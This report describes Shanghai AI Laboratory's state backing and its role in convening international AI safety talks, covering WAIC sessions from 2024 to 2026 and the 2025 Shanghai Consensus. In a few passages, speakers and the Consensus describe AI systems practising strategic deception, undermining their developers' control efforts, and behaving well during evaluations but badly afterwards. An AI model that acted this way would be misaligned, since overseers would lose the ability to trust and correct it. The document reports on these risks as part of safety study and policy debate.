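# Shanghai AI Laboratory as a Convener of International AI Safety Dialogue

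## The laboratory, its state sponsors and the terms of AI diplomacy

Shanghai AI Laboratory (上海人工智能实验室, SHLAB in some sources) is a state-backed research institute in Shanghai. Its researchers build artificial intelligence models, publish tests of how capable and safe such models are, and help draft Chinese technical standards. Since 2024 the laboratory has also taken on a diplomatic role, running sessions on AI safety at the city's yearly AI conference, receiving foreign scientists, and co-writing guidance on AI risk with internationally focused partners. It is not a ministry, and its staff do not negotiate for China. But the city government launched it and helps fund it, so foreign visitors have to judge for themselves how much of what they hear there reflects policy rather than science.

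### A product of industrial policy

Gong Zheng, then Shanghai's acting mayor, unveiled the laboratory on 11 July 2020, the closing day of that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC). The occasion was largely commercial. *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020) reported investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan at the same ceremony, including eight AI investment funds and 36 industrial projects from companies such as Baidu and Huawei. The city also launched an AI industry association and two other platforms for the sector that day. The laboratory's stated aims were to support China's AI industry and to become a world-class source of new theory and technology. Safety was not its stated focus, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 study of Chinese institutions that do work similar to that of the British and American AI safety institutes.

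The laboratory claimed national standing early. In September 2021 its first director, Tang Xiao'ou, described it as "a new national research institution in AI centred in Shanghai" at the opening of a joint institute with the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK). CUHK (2021) lists the head of Shanghai's science commission and an official from the central government's Liaison Office in Hong Kong among the guests. China University Jobs' *About Shanghai AI Laboratory*, a description for job-seekers, calls the laboratory a "national-level new-type research institute". "National-level" indicates the laboratory's rank but not who funds it. "New-type" refers to a category in Chinese science policy that explains much about how the laboratory can behave.

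### What a new-type research institution is

Chinese state laboratories have long had trouble turning research into products, and new-type research institutions (新型研发机构) were one response. Conlé (2024), in *Guangdong's New R&D Institutes*, traces them to Guangdong province in the 1990s, where their role was to pass knowledge on to industry. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology set national rules in its *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019), which defined such an institution as an independent legal entity that mainly carries out research, technological innovation and R&D services, has more than one kind of investor and can hire on flexible terms.

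This is a policy category and not a single legal form. An institution can enter it with any of three registrations:

- a public institution (事业单位), a non-profit body that a government department creates and leads;
- a private non-enterprise unit, roughly a non-profit organisation;
- an enterprise.

A Chinese university is usually a public institution, so a new-type institution may have the same legal form. However, teaching is not among the main tasks that the ministry listed for new-type institutions. Their wages follow the market, and university staff can work at them part-time under contract. They also differ from companies in how they treat profit. The ministry told non-profit institutions in the category not to pay dividends to their funders, and it encouraged those registered as enterprises to put their profits back into research. A new-type institution chooses its own research topics.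 By contrast, the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a ministry institute within the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and its experts often publish articles that set out that ministry's view.

Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, emphasizes this looseness. In a July 2026 interview, *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当* (Fan and Jiang, 2026), he described academic committees that replace the usual chain of institute heads. The young researchers who lead them decide together on research directions, resources and the assessment of results.

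The state still has power over such an institution. Under the 2019 rules, the head is selected by and answers to a board of directors, on which the funders should have seats. The institution must also have a Communist Party organisation to ensure that the Party's leadership is "fully and properly implemented". The ministry also ruled that whoever establishes an institution can dissolve it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2019 rules, describes the new-type institutions as "not state-run". That is a fair description of their daily management, but a government that funds an institution, sits on its board and can dissolve it has little need to run it.

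It is harder to establish how far the laboratory follows this template. There appears to be no public record of which of the three registrations it holds, who sits on its board or who formally appointed its two directors. If the general rule applied, a board that included the laboratory's funders chose both directors, but this is an inference.

### Who pays

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists the Shanghai municipal government as a funder of the laboratory and leaves open whether the central government also contributes. Some unofficial sources describe the laboratory as a "national lab", a status that would make central funding more likely. The 2019 rules allow funding from founders, research grants, government purchases of services, consulting and technology transfer. They also invite local governments to help with buildings, equipment, staff housing and running costs.

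Shanghai has added a system of its own. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission has registered 36 new-type institutions and reviews their performance. The commission says those with strategic tasks get funding over long cycles, which would suit a laboratory that must pay for years of computing power and salaries before it has results.

No official or scholarly figure for the laboratory's budget or staff size appears to be public. The ministry encourages new-type institutions to publish annual reports but does not require them to.

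The laboratory also helps distribute public money. In 2025 it and the city's science commission jointly issued a call for basic research on large AI models. According to NYU Shanghai's *2025 STCSM Special Program on Fundamental Research*, one part of the call offered 500,000 yuan for each one-year project, with up to two projects per research direction. The sums are small, but the laboratory does some of a government department's work when it issues such a call, so a foreign partner would be only half right to think of it as a grantee.

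### Two directors and SenseTime

Tang Xiao'ou founded SenseTime, one of China's largest computer vision companies, and directed the laboratory until his death in late 2023. The company and the laboratory worked closely together and jointly launched OpenGVLab, a computer vision platform that SenseTime said would make large pre-trained models available to universities and industry. Some researchers have held posts at both. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* names two, Conghui He and Yu Liu, but does not measure the overlap or compare it with that at other institutes. The tie continued after Tang's death in at least one project, a mid-2024 guide to evaluating the safety of multimodal models (models that handle images or other data as well as text). Its drafters included SenseTime's Shanghai subsidiary, the laboratory (under a second name, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center) and a research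 institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

This history matters to the laboratory's international work because the US government has sanctioned SenseTime over its role in surveillance in Xinjiang, and a foreign university or agency that checks the laboratory's background will quickly find the connection.

Zhou Bowen took over the laboratory in July 2024. According to the *Profile* of the laboratory by MERICS, a German think tank on China, he had been chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group and then director of AI research at the Chinese online retailer JD.com. His long career at an American company was useful preparation for hosting American scientists. At WAIC the month he took over, he argued that investment in safety had fallen behind investment in capability and proposed the "AI-45° Law", under which the two should advance in proportion. The laboratory's in-house safety group, the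 Center for Safe and Trustworthy AI, is separate from the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory, which the laboratory and the municipal government announced as a collaboration that same month.

### A developer as well as a host

The laboratory builds its own AI systems under the name Shusheng (书生, "scholar"; Intern in English). At WAIC in July 2026, Zhou presented a new Shusheng platform for scientific research, which is meant to carry a project from hypothesis to physical experiment. MERICS places state-backed laboratories like this one among the leaders of advanced AI development in China, whereas large technology companies dominate in the United States. In the summer of 2025, the laboratory recruited worldwide for work on large models, robotics and AI for science, as well as trustworthy AI, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab launches summer recruitment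 for global research talent* (2025).

The laboratory also runs OpenCompass, a platform that ranks language models from China and elsewhere on existing tests, including some safety tests. This mix of work is useful for dialogue because people who train large models know what can go wrong in training and can discuss it in detail with their foreign counterparts. But it also gives the laboratory an interest in the outcome, since a rule that slowed the development of advanced models would slow the development of its own. Its staff also make their safety proposals while the laboratory is still under the 2020 mandate to support Chinese industry.

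### The conference

WAIC has taken place in Shanghai every year since 2018. It combines a trade fair with a policy forum, and the government supports both. Thome (2026) recounts in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* that when city officials introduced the first edition, they named the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology among the bodies that had approved and co-hosted it. Shanghai's AI plan for 2019 to 2021 tasked the conference with gathering "global innovation resources" in the city. The 2020 edition, held partly online because of the pandemic, had more than 550 keynote speakers, including seven winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

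The conference has become a place where China announces its views on governing AI. The 2024 edition produced a Shanghai Declaration on AI development and safety, and the 2025 edition a 13-point action plan on global governance. The officials on stage have also become more senior, and Xi Jinping appeared in person in 2026. Thome lists Elon Musk, Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton among the foreign guests who spoke between 2019 and 2025. None of the Western technologists and former officials on the list came in 2026, though the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, gave an opening address.

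WAIC gives the laboratory a venue, an audience and a reason for foreigners to be in Shanghai in July. The drawback is that a scientific session there is part of an event with a political message that the session's organisers do not write.

### What the talks are about

Most of the laboratory's international work concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Two kinds of danger recur in this work. Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system, such as a cyberattack or help with making a biological weapon. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it. Zhou made much the same distinction in the 2026 interview, separating the risks of AI as a tool from the risks of AI as a thinking subject. He said the tool can attack computer networks or repair them, and likened the thinking subject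 to a tiger cub that is charming when small and may turn on people once grown.

Some terms can mislead across languages. The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese document on AI 安全 may cover accidents, hackers, politically forbidden content, or all three. "Control" in Chinese policy papers sometimes means the government's control over how people develop and use AI, rather than human control over a particular machine.

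An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests for risks from advanced AI. Britain and the United States set up the first in late 2023, and other countries followed. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union met as a network for the first time in November 2024. China, which had no such institute, was absent, so foreign governments that wanted technical talks with China had to find a partner themselves. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* recommended five candidates, including the laboratory, which it suggested as a partner for technical research, evaluations and international cooperation. The study was more cautious about Peng Cheng Lab, another state-backed institute, because of its close links to the Chinese military. MERICS argued that Europe had a practical interest in engaging the laboratory because the EU's AI Office lacked comparable technical depth.

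### Between official talks and Track II

Diplomats distinguish official talks, in which people speak for their governments and can commit them, from Track II dialogue, in which people from different countries discuss policy without representing their governments. One example of Track II is the series of talks on AI between a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Participants can try out ideas in such talks without any government having to disown the ones that fail.

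The laboratory's scientists do not fit well as either government representatives or private experts. They cannot commit China to anything, and a statement signed by their director does not bind any ministry. But they are not private experts in the way a retired official or think-tank scholar might be, because they work for an institute that the state helps to fund and that, under the general rules, houses a Party organisation. This makes Zhou's public remarks hard to interpret. In the same 2026 interview, he praised the Chinese leadership for consistently balancing development and security, and contrasted this with the swings between America's two parties and the disagreements among European states. He may well believe this, but a foreign listener cannot tell his own judgement from the loyalty his post demands.

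The ambiguity has some advantages. A foreign scientist can meet the laboratory's staff without the formalities of a government meeting, and can reasonably expect that the staff's public statements are at least tolerable to their state sponsors and that some of the conversation will reach those sponsors. The 2019 rules provide a basis for this contact. The ministry told new-type institutions to keep to research and not to expand into other fields, but it also urged them to take an active part in international scientific exchange and to work with foreign universities and companies. The ministry did not list diplomacy among their activities, so the laboratory's convening work has to count as science.

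By October 2024, senior staff at the laboratory had attended international meetings on AI safety organised by others, and the laboratory was understood to want a larger part in them. But *Chinese AISI Counterparts* identified no international cooperation on safety that the laboratory had organised itself.

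## The laboratory's sessions at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2024 to 2026

The laboratory does its most visible diplomatic work at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference each July. In 2025 and 2026 its staff organised one of the conference's science sessions, which let them choose the subject and speakers. They also speak at sessions where others make those choices, including the safety forum run by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and governance.

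| Year | Session | Organiser | The laboratory's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum | Concordia AI | Zhou Bowen gave the closing remarks; three colleagues joined panels |
| 2025 | Main Forum | WAIC | Zhou sat on a panel |
| 2025 | Scientific Frontiers plenary | The laboratory, Xuhui District and the Global Artificial Intelligence Academic Alliance | Co-organiser; Zhou gave a keynote and talked with Geoffrey Hinton on stage |
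| 2026 | Science Frontier Forum | The laboratory, on behalf of WAIC's organising committee | Organiser; Zhou gave a keynote |
| 2026 | Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum | Concordia AI | Zhou was a speaker |

### The AI-45° Law

The AI-45° Law that Zhou presented in July 2024 is a rule of thumb drawn as a graph, with AI performance on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. According to Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), AI should develop over the long term along a 45-degree line, so that every gain in performance comes with an equal gain in safety. Wang Yingchun, deputy director of the laboratory's governance research centre, put the ratio at roughly 1:1.

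The law allows a system to depart briefly from the line, but not to stay below it, where the system has outgrown its safeguards, or above it, where it has given up performance that industry could have used. Because the law limits caution as well as speed, it is easy to reconcile with the Chinese leadership's formula of "coordinating development and security". Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a recap of the 2025 conference, reports that Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's central planning agency, cited the law there as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety.

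Zhou also suggested setting red lines and yellow lines. A red line marks a level of risk that an AI system must not reach or a behaviour it must not show. A yellow line is a lower threshold that gives early warning that extra safeguards are needed. The 45-degree line compares safety with performance but limits neither, so a very capable system could sit on it and still be dangerous enough to cross a red line. The laboratory set out red and yellow lines a year later in the risk framework it released with Concordia AI.

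The weak point is the word "proportional", because an angle on a graph depends on the units of the axes, and Xinhua Silk Road gives none. A developer might measure performance by the share of coding tasks a model solves, and safety by the share of harmful requests it refuses. If a new version solves 60% of the tasks, up from 40%, and refuses 90% of the harmful requests, up from 80%, performance has risen by 20 points and safety by only 10, so the model is falling below the line. But the developer could just as reasonably count failures. Unsolved tasks have fallen by a third and harmful answers by half, which puts safety ahead. The law also sets no limit on how long a "short-term" departure may last.

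Capabilities and safety work could both be measured in money, and two Chinese academics proposed how much to spend on safety at Concordia AI's forum in 2024. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University suggested 10% of AI research and development, and Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University supported a third. An auditor could check either figure. Wang's 1:1 ratio would take half the budget if it referred to spending, but he described it as a balance between capabilities and safety measures and did not tie it to money.

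This looseness has probably helped the law spread, since a foreign scientist or a Chinese ministry can endorse it without accepting any particular limit. Xinhua Silk Road, a service of China's state news agency, reported "positive responses in the international community" but quoted no foreign scientist. By July 2026 Zhou was explaining the idea to Fan and Jiang by comparing it to mountaineering, in which each step up needs firm ground underfoot. This comparison is easier to understand than the graph, but it is even harder to turn into a measurement.

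### 2024: guests at Concordia AI's forum

Zhou gave the closing remarks at Concordia AI's forum on 5 July 2024, where foreign specialists heard the law explained. He warned of malicious use, risks to society as a whole and a possible loss of control as AI approached what he called "SuperAI". His colleagues Wang, Shao Jing (who led work on the safety of large models) and Qiao Yu (an assistant director) spoke on panels.

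At the forum, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, summarised the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety. Other foreign speakers came from the University of California, Berkeley, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Oxford, the French research institute Inria and the Singapore government.

According to Concordia AI's account of the day, Shao, Dawn Song of Berkeley and two other Chinese researchers agreed during a panel that existing methods of training models to behave as intended could not ensure safety. Qiao said that understanding of the risks from large models was limited and asked for more rigorous tests. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an American industry body, wanted a "shared vocabulary" so that a term such as red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses)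 would mean the same thing everywhere. He and Qiao both called for international cooperation.

The speakers also discussed why governments had made so little progress. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Carnegie's president, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University acknowledged that Washington and Beijing may have expected different things from their official AI talks. Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, recommended "safety in parallel" over "safety by agreement", an approach in which experts in each country would compare good practice first and any high-level agreement would come later. This approach suits a body like the laboratory, whose scientists can compare methods but cannot sign agreements for China.

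### 2025: a plenary of its own

On 26 July 2025 the laboratory co-organised the Scientific Frontiers plenary with the government of Shanghai's Xuhui district and the Global Artificial Intelligence Academic Alliance. It was one of the conference's two plenary sessions, the most prominent events after the Main Forum. Concordia AI lists three officials among the speakers: China's climate envoy, a Shanghai vice mayor and a vice minister from the science ministry. The other plenary, on development and safety, was held by the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself abroad as the country's counterpart to AI safety institutes.

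Safety was a minor theme of the laboratory's 2025 session. *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) lists security technology as one of seven areas in which the laboratory announced results. The two roundtables covered AI in science and the step from digital to physical intelligence. The foreign guests included Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and Hinton, who appears to have been on his first visit to China. Hinton also held a conversation with Zhou on stage. The city government published a photograph of the two men and called their dialogue "thought-provoking", but did not report what they said.

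In his keynote, Zhou proposed a scale from L1 to L5 that ranks AI systems by capability and attaches a safety standard to each level. He gave the example of L4, which he named "Architect". He said a system at this level outperforms 99% of human experts in many fields and should have "evolutionary reflective capabilities" to keep it safe, meaning the ability to examine and correct its own behaviour as it develops.

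The scale partly repairs the AI-45° Law. A developer no longer has to measure safety and capability in the same unit, because each level of one calls for a stated level of the other. A tester could also roughly check the capability half of L4 by comparing a system with human experts. The safety half is harder to check, because a capacity for reflection is a feature of a system's design and does not prove that the system will behave well. The system could also use that capacity to hide its faults.

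At the same conference, Zhou made the more practical suggestion that the government should monitor AI systems for vulnerabilities, according to Briefly's *Inside the Summit Where China Pitched Its AI Agenda to the World*, a summary of press coverage. Zhou headed a state-backed laboratory that tests models, so he was also proposing more of the kind of work it does.

### Who arranged Hinton's meetings with officials

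Before the conference, Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo, which ranks just below the Party's top leadership committee. The Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie joined Hinton at the meeting. During the conference, Hinton met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and other officials from the ministry.

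There is no evidence that the laboratory arranged either of these meetings, although Hinton appeared on its stage and a vice minister was among its speakers. Concordia AI reports both meetings but does not say who arranged them. All four of Chen's visitors spoke at the Main Forum, whereas the published accounts place only one of them, Hinton, at the laboratory's plenary. The conference's organisers are therefore more likely than the laboratory to have hosted the meeting with Chen. For the second meeting, the ministry could have invited Hinton itself.

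Neither meeting produced a commitment. Chen spoke of a global governance framework for a "beneficial, safe, and fair future", and Long assured Hinton that China valued both development and safety. Hinton told Long that AI "poses multiple safety risks and must remain under human control". Official summaries do not specify which risks they discussed. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, because his public speeches that week focused on it.

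### 2026: the Science Frontier Forum

The laboratory's 2026 session took place on 17 July, the day Xi Jinping opened the conference. Long and Wang (2026) covered it in *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* for *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper. They name the ministry as the "guiding unit", WAIC's organising committee as the host and the laboratory as the organiser. In this arrangement, which is common in China, the guiding body gives its authority, the host lends its name and the organiser runs the event.

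Zhou's keynote was again mostly about science. He contrasted coding, where AI's success rate had risen from about 5% to 88%, with scientific research, where the best models still completed only about 3% of tasks from start to finish. Xie (2026) reports in *周伯文WAIC主旨演讲* that Zhou also launched the new Shusheng platform in the speech. Paul Triolo, an American technology analyst who attended the conference, writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, that Zhou gave a presentation about testing models and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) throughout their development. Triolo does not name the session, and Zhou gave more than one talk that week, so this may not have been the keynote.

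The forum's first discussion, on AI in science, had five speakers, all from Chinese research institutions. The safety discussion was more international. Bengio, speaking by video, called AI an unprecedented power that could do great harm if people made reckless decisions or used it for the benefit of a few. He asked governments to recognise its misuse as a security threat to all humanity.

The Chinese speakers mostly debated where safeguards should sit. Xiong Hui of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) described three levels:

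- an AI system does not dare to do harm, because outside rules and penalties deter it;
- it cannot do harm, because its developers have built the limits into its mathematics and algorithms;
- it does not want to do harm, because it shares human values.

He admitted that most current work stops at the first level. Gao Xinbo, president of Xidian University, went further and argued that adding patches and guardrails from outside had already failed, because a system that can reason, plan and use tools can also find the gaps in its protection and practise "strategic deception". Jiang Yugang of Fudan University was less ready to give up on outside enforcement, saying that AI, like people, needs both moral education and police.

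The foreign researchers were more concerned with openness, or whether developers should publish their models for anyone to download and change. Jeff Wu, an independent researcher, leaned strongly towards openness because he did not want a future in which powerful systems were closed to outside inspection, but he accepted that some knowledge is dangerous once it spreads. Sören Mindermann, who leads technical research on AI science and policy at Cambridge, thought the main question was how to release models. He proposed that developers remove the most dangerous knowledge about pandemics from training data, because it is hard to remove from a model after training. He also proposed that cloud companies check the identity of users who want high-risk capabilities.

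These positions conflict, though Long and Wang report no direct argument between Chinese and foreign speakers. Filtering the training data would meet Gao's objection because it builds the safeguard into the model. Identity checks are the kind of outside barrier he considered broken, and they do not restrain a user who runs a downloaded model on private hardware. Openness was also the more delicate subject for the hosts, because Xi had encouraged open-source AI in his speech that day. The newspaper quotes no Chinese participants on the subject.

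### What political rank brought to the stage

Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking official, attended WAIC in 2024 and 2025, the first official of his rank to do so. His message hardly changed between the two years, and the government did not publish the full text of his 2025 remarks. President Xi Jinping's appearance in 2026 raised the conference to the level of a diplomatic summit. According to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand also spoke, and Chen Jining presided.

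Chen's role suits an event led by the city. On the Sinica podcast episode *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026*, the host and guests called WAIC "Shanghai's baby", in contrast to the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which China's internet regulator runs. Shanghai is thus the main patron of both the laboratory and the conference, and when national leaders attend, the laboratory gains a more prominent platform without having to lobby Beijing for one.

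In a sentence of particular interest to safety researchers, the official English version of Xi's speech, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), calls on people to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (失控). In the Chinese original, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve these measures (越…越, "the more … the more"). This link between the two speeds, which is missing from the translation, is roughly the idea behind the AI-45° Law. There is no evidence that Xi's speechwriters had Zhou's law in mind, but the laboratory can now present its idea as consistent with the words of China's top leader.

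What Xi meant by loss of control is uncertain. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically. She thought he was probably referring to AI systems going wrong, but doubted that the remark showed concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's main theory journal had used human control more broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power. Earlier in the speech, just after asking that AI always stay under human control, Xi had objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls.

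Other specialists were more impressed. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group pointed out that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their speeches or mention it in a list. She linked the new emphasis to the progress of Chinese models, which gave Beijing more reason to worry and more need to look responsible abroad. A leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

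### Who came and who stayed away

The American presence shrank as the political rank of the speakers rose. Concordia AI's account of its 2024 forum and its recap of the 2025 conference mention no serving US official. The Americans they mention are academics, think-tank staff and former executives, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who sat on a Main Forum panel with Zhou in 2025.

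American AI companies also kept some distance, but they did not boycott the event. In 2024 the leading developers were represented indirectly by Meserole's Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded, and Irene Solaiman spoke for Hugging Face, which hosts open models. China Daily (2025) named Amazon and Google among the companies due to exhibit in 2025. Its list, which was not exhaustive, did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, was in Shanghai that week for a separate scientists' meeting. Exhibiting or having an adviser in the city is much less involvement than sending a delegation of safety researchers, and the laboratory's own plenary appears to have had no speaker from an American developer.

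The official figures for 2026 were larger than ever. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, and 432 foreign speakers among 1,568 experts, a little over a quarter. It does not break these totals down by country, but Thome finds that American representation had declined as the conference became more international.

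Some Western specialists still took part. The newsletter *AI Safety in China*, published by Concordia AI, lists the speakers at Concordia AI's 2026 forum as including Zhou, Bengio, Alondra Nelson (a former head of the White House science office) and Amandeep Singh Gill (the UN's technology envoy). They spoke about open models, global governance and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Bengio spoke at Concordia AI's events in both 2024 and 2026, so his appearance at the laboratory's session was not a special achievement for the laboratory.

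### Exchange or display

Sessions like these are arguably mainly for show. The laboratory launched products at both of its own, and official coverage of the 2025 plenary gave more detail about who was on stage than about what they discussed. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy, told DigiChina that officials and academics used "careful language on stage" in 2026 and that companies would study it for policy guidance. By her description, the main audience for such speeches is domestic, and foreign guests are there partly to be seen.

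Concordia AI counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance at WAIC in 2024 and 16 in 2025, when the conference had more than 100 smaller forums in all. Although the number of safety forums hardly grew, the subject became more prominent, with a plenary in 2025 and a mention by Xi in 2026.

The best evidence of real exchange comes from the smaller sessions. Sacks found that the minor forums of 2026 had deeper discussions, on questions such as whether AI agents should have legal liability and whether agents from different countries could work together. Alvin Wang Graylin, who writes on technology for the Asia Society, heard a detailed proposal at a session on cooperation over advanced AI. Its speakers argued that countries do not need a common rulebook if they agree on how to describe and report incidents. They cited the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on avoiding incidents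 at sea, which the two sides reached without trusting each other. Concordia AI's 2024 forum is also evidence of real exchange, because Chinese and American researchers publicly admitted there that their safety methods did not work well enough. The laboratory's 2026 forum produced Mindermann's two proposals, which are specific enough for a government to adopt or reject. The contrast between Concordia AI's forum and the laboratory's sessions may be smaller than it looks, because Concordia AI wrote up its own event at length, while the laboratory's sessions are known mostly through short official reports.

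Public panels show foreigners what a Chinese institution is willing to say in front of its sponsors, but foreigners may mistake the laboratory for a typical Chinese developer. Triolo concluded from the 2026 conference that outsiders should now take China's safety community seriously, and he judged the laboratory to be perhaps the country's most technically capable tester of frontier models. In the same publication, Graylin reported that Chinese AI companies generally treat safety as regulatory compliance and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. These findings are compatible because Triolo was describing research institutes and Graylin mainly companies and regulators. Triolo also found little public evidence that the laboratory has any legal power to demand access to companies' models before release. Even full agreement between a foreign scientist and Zhou's staff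 on a panel may therefore not change what Alibaba or DeepSeek does.

Much of the substantive conversation happened away from the stage. Triolo described the closed-door meetings on safety policy at WAIC 2025 as productive, according to Briefly. That week, Concordia AI, Carnegie and several university centres held a private workshop on early warning and crisis coordination, under rules that forbid participants to reveal who said what. The most concrete statement by scientists that July, the Shanghai Consensus, came from a separate dialogue that ended the day before the conference opened.

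## Co-hosting the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai, July 2025

The Shanghai Consensus came out of the fourth meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series in which senior scientists from China and the West discuss the most extreme risks from AI. The laboratory co-hosted the meeting from 22 to 25 July 2025. As of October 2024, it had no known record of organising such talks, so this was probably its first time as a host.

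### How a dialogue works

Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell work in North America, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, co-founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, runs the series and has co-hosted each of the last three meetings with different partners. There seems to be no published account of how the organisers choose guests, though the founders and a few others, such as Gillian Hadfield, return repeatedly.

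Only some details of the funding are public. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that the Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. This protects the dialogues from the suspicion that a developer such as OpenAI or Alibaba has paid for a place. But the page does not name the Forum's donors, and a ban on corporate money would not stop a state-backed institute like the laboratory from paying for rooms or hotels.

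The scientists first meet in private. In Venice in September 2024 they discussed early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, international governance and ways to verify what developers and states claim about safety. They turn these discussions into a joint statement and present it to more powerful people. In Beijing in March 2024 they met senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and in Venice they met policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The public sees only the statement and a short summary, so outsiders cannot tell who argued for which sentence or what anyone conceded to reach agreement.

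Signatories appear with their job titles and employers. IDAIS does not say in what capacity they sign, but presumably they sign for themselves. A research scientist cannot normally make commitments for an employer, and few employees of companies or state institutes could take part in a Track II dialogue if their signatures counted as institutional policy.

### What each host brought

The published accounts differ slightly on the roles of the three hosts. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* names the Safe AI Forum as the host, "in partnership with" the laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research institute that Yao heads. Huanqiu's *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (2025), a Chinese news report, presents all three as equal organisers and lists the Qi Zhi Institute first. Neither explains who paid, sent the invitations or ran the sessions.

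Some of the division of labour can still be inferred. The Safe AI Forum knew the format and most of the guests from earlier meetings. Yao, a founder of the series, was at the Qi Zhi Institute, and two of the institute's principal investigators also signed the statement. The laboratory contributed at least its director, Zhou Bowen, who attended, and two scientists who signed the statement.

After their technical discussions, the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. The laboratory, as a state-backed host in Shanghai, could certainly have helped to arrange this, but the series evidently had its own access to such people. Participants in the Beijing dialogue had met senior officials and executives in much the same way 16 months earlier, when nobody from the laboratory was among the signatories.

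The meeting ended the day before WAIC opened, and Geoffrey Hinton, Russell, Yao and Hadfield stayed to speak there. By co-hosting, the laboratory's scientists could spend several days in private with some of that weekend's speakers. Bengio joined the dialogue remotely, according to Huanqiu.

### What the Shanghai Consensus claims and asks for

The statement's Chinese title translates as "Ensuring the alignment and human control of advanced AI systems, to safeguard human well-being". Its central claim, supported with several examples and case studies, is that some current systems show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". A system has the capability if it can deceive its developers, and the propensity if it tends to do so. Propensity is harder to establish, because researchers often observe such behaviour in scenarios they have built to provoke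 it, and a model that schemes in a contrived test may rarely do so in ordinary use.

The signatories then argue that if today's systems already mislead their developers, systems more intelligent than humans might escape human control altogether or be exploited by criminals. This is an extrapolation, and Huanqiu's summary of the statement presents it as one. A reader could accept every case study and still doubt that the behaviour will grow with intelligence, or expect developers to train it away. But the signatories are asking for precautions, which can be justified without certainty.

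They make three requests:

- **Safety assurance.** Developers of advanced models should have to carry out rigorous safety evaluations and red-teaming, and to monitor their models both before and after release.
- **Verifiable red lines.** Countries should agree on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.
- **Safe-by-design research.** Scientists should look for ways to build systems that are safe from the start, instead of adding safeguards later.

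The claim about deception makes the first two requests harder to carry out. A model that can deceive its developers may also behave well during an evaluation and badly afterwards, so a good test result is weaker evidence that the model is safe. An international body checking compliance with the red lines would face the same problem. This is a reason to monitor models after release, as requested in the statement. It is also probably the best argument for the third request, because a system whose design guarantees certain limits would depend less on passing tests.

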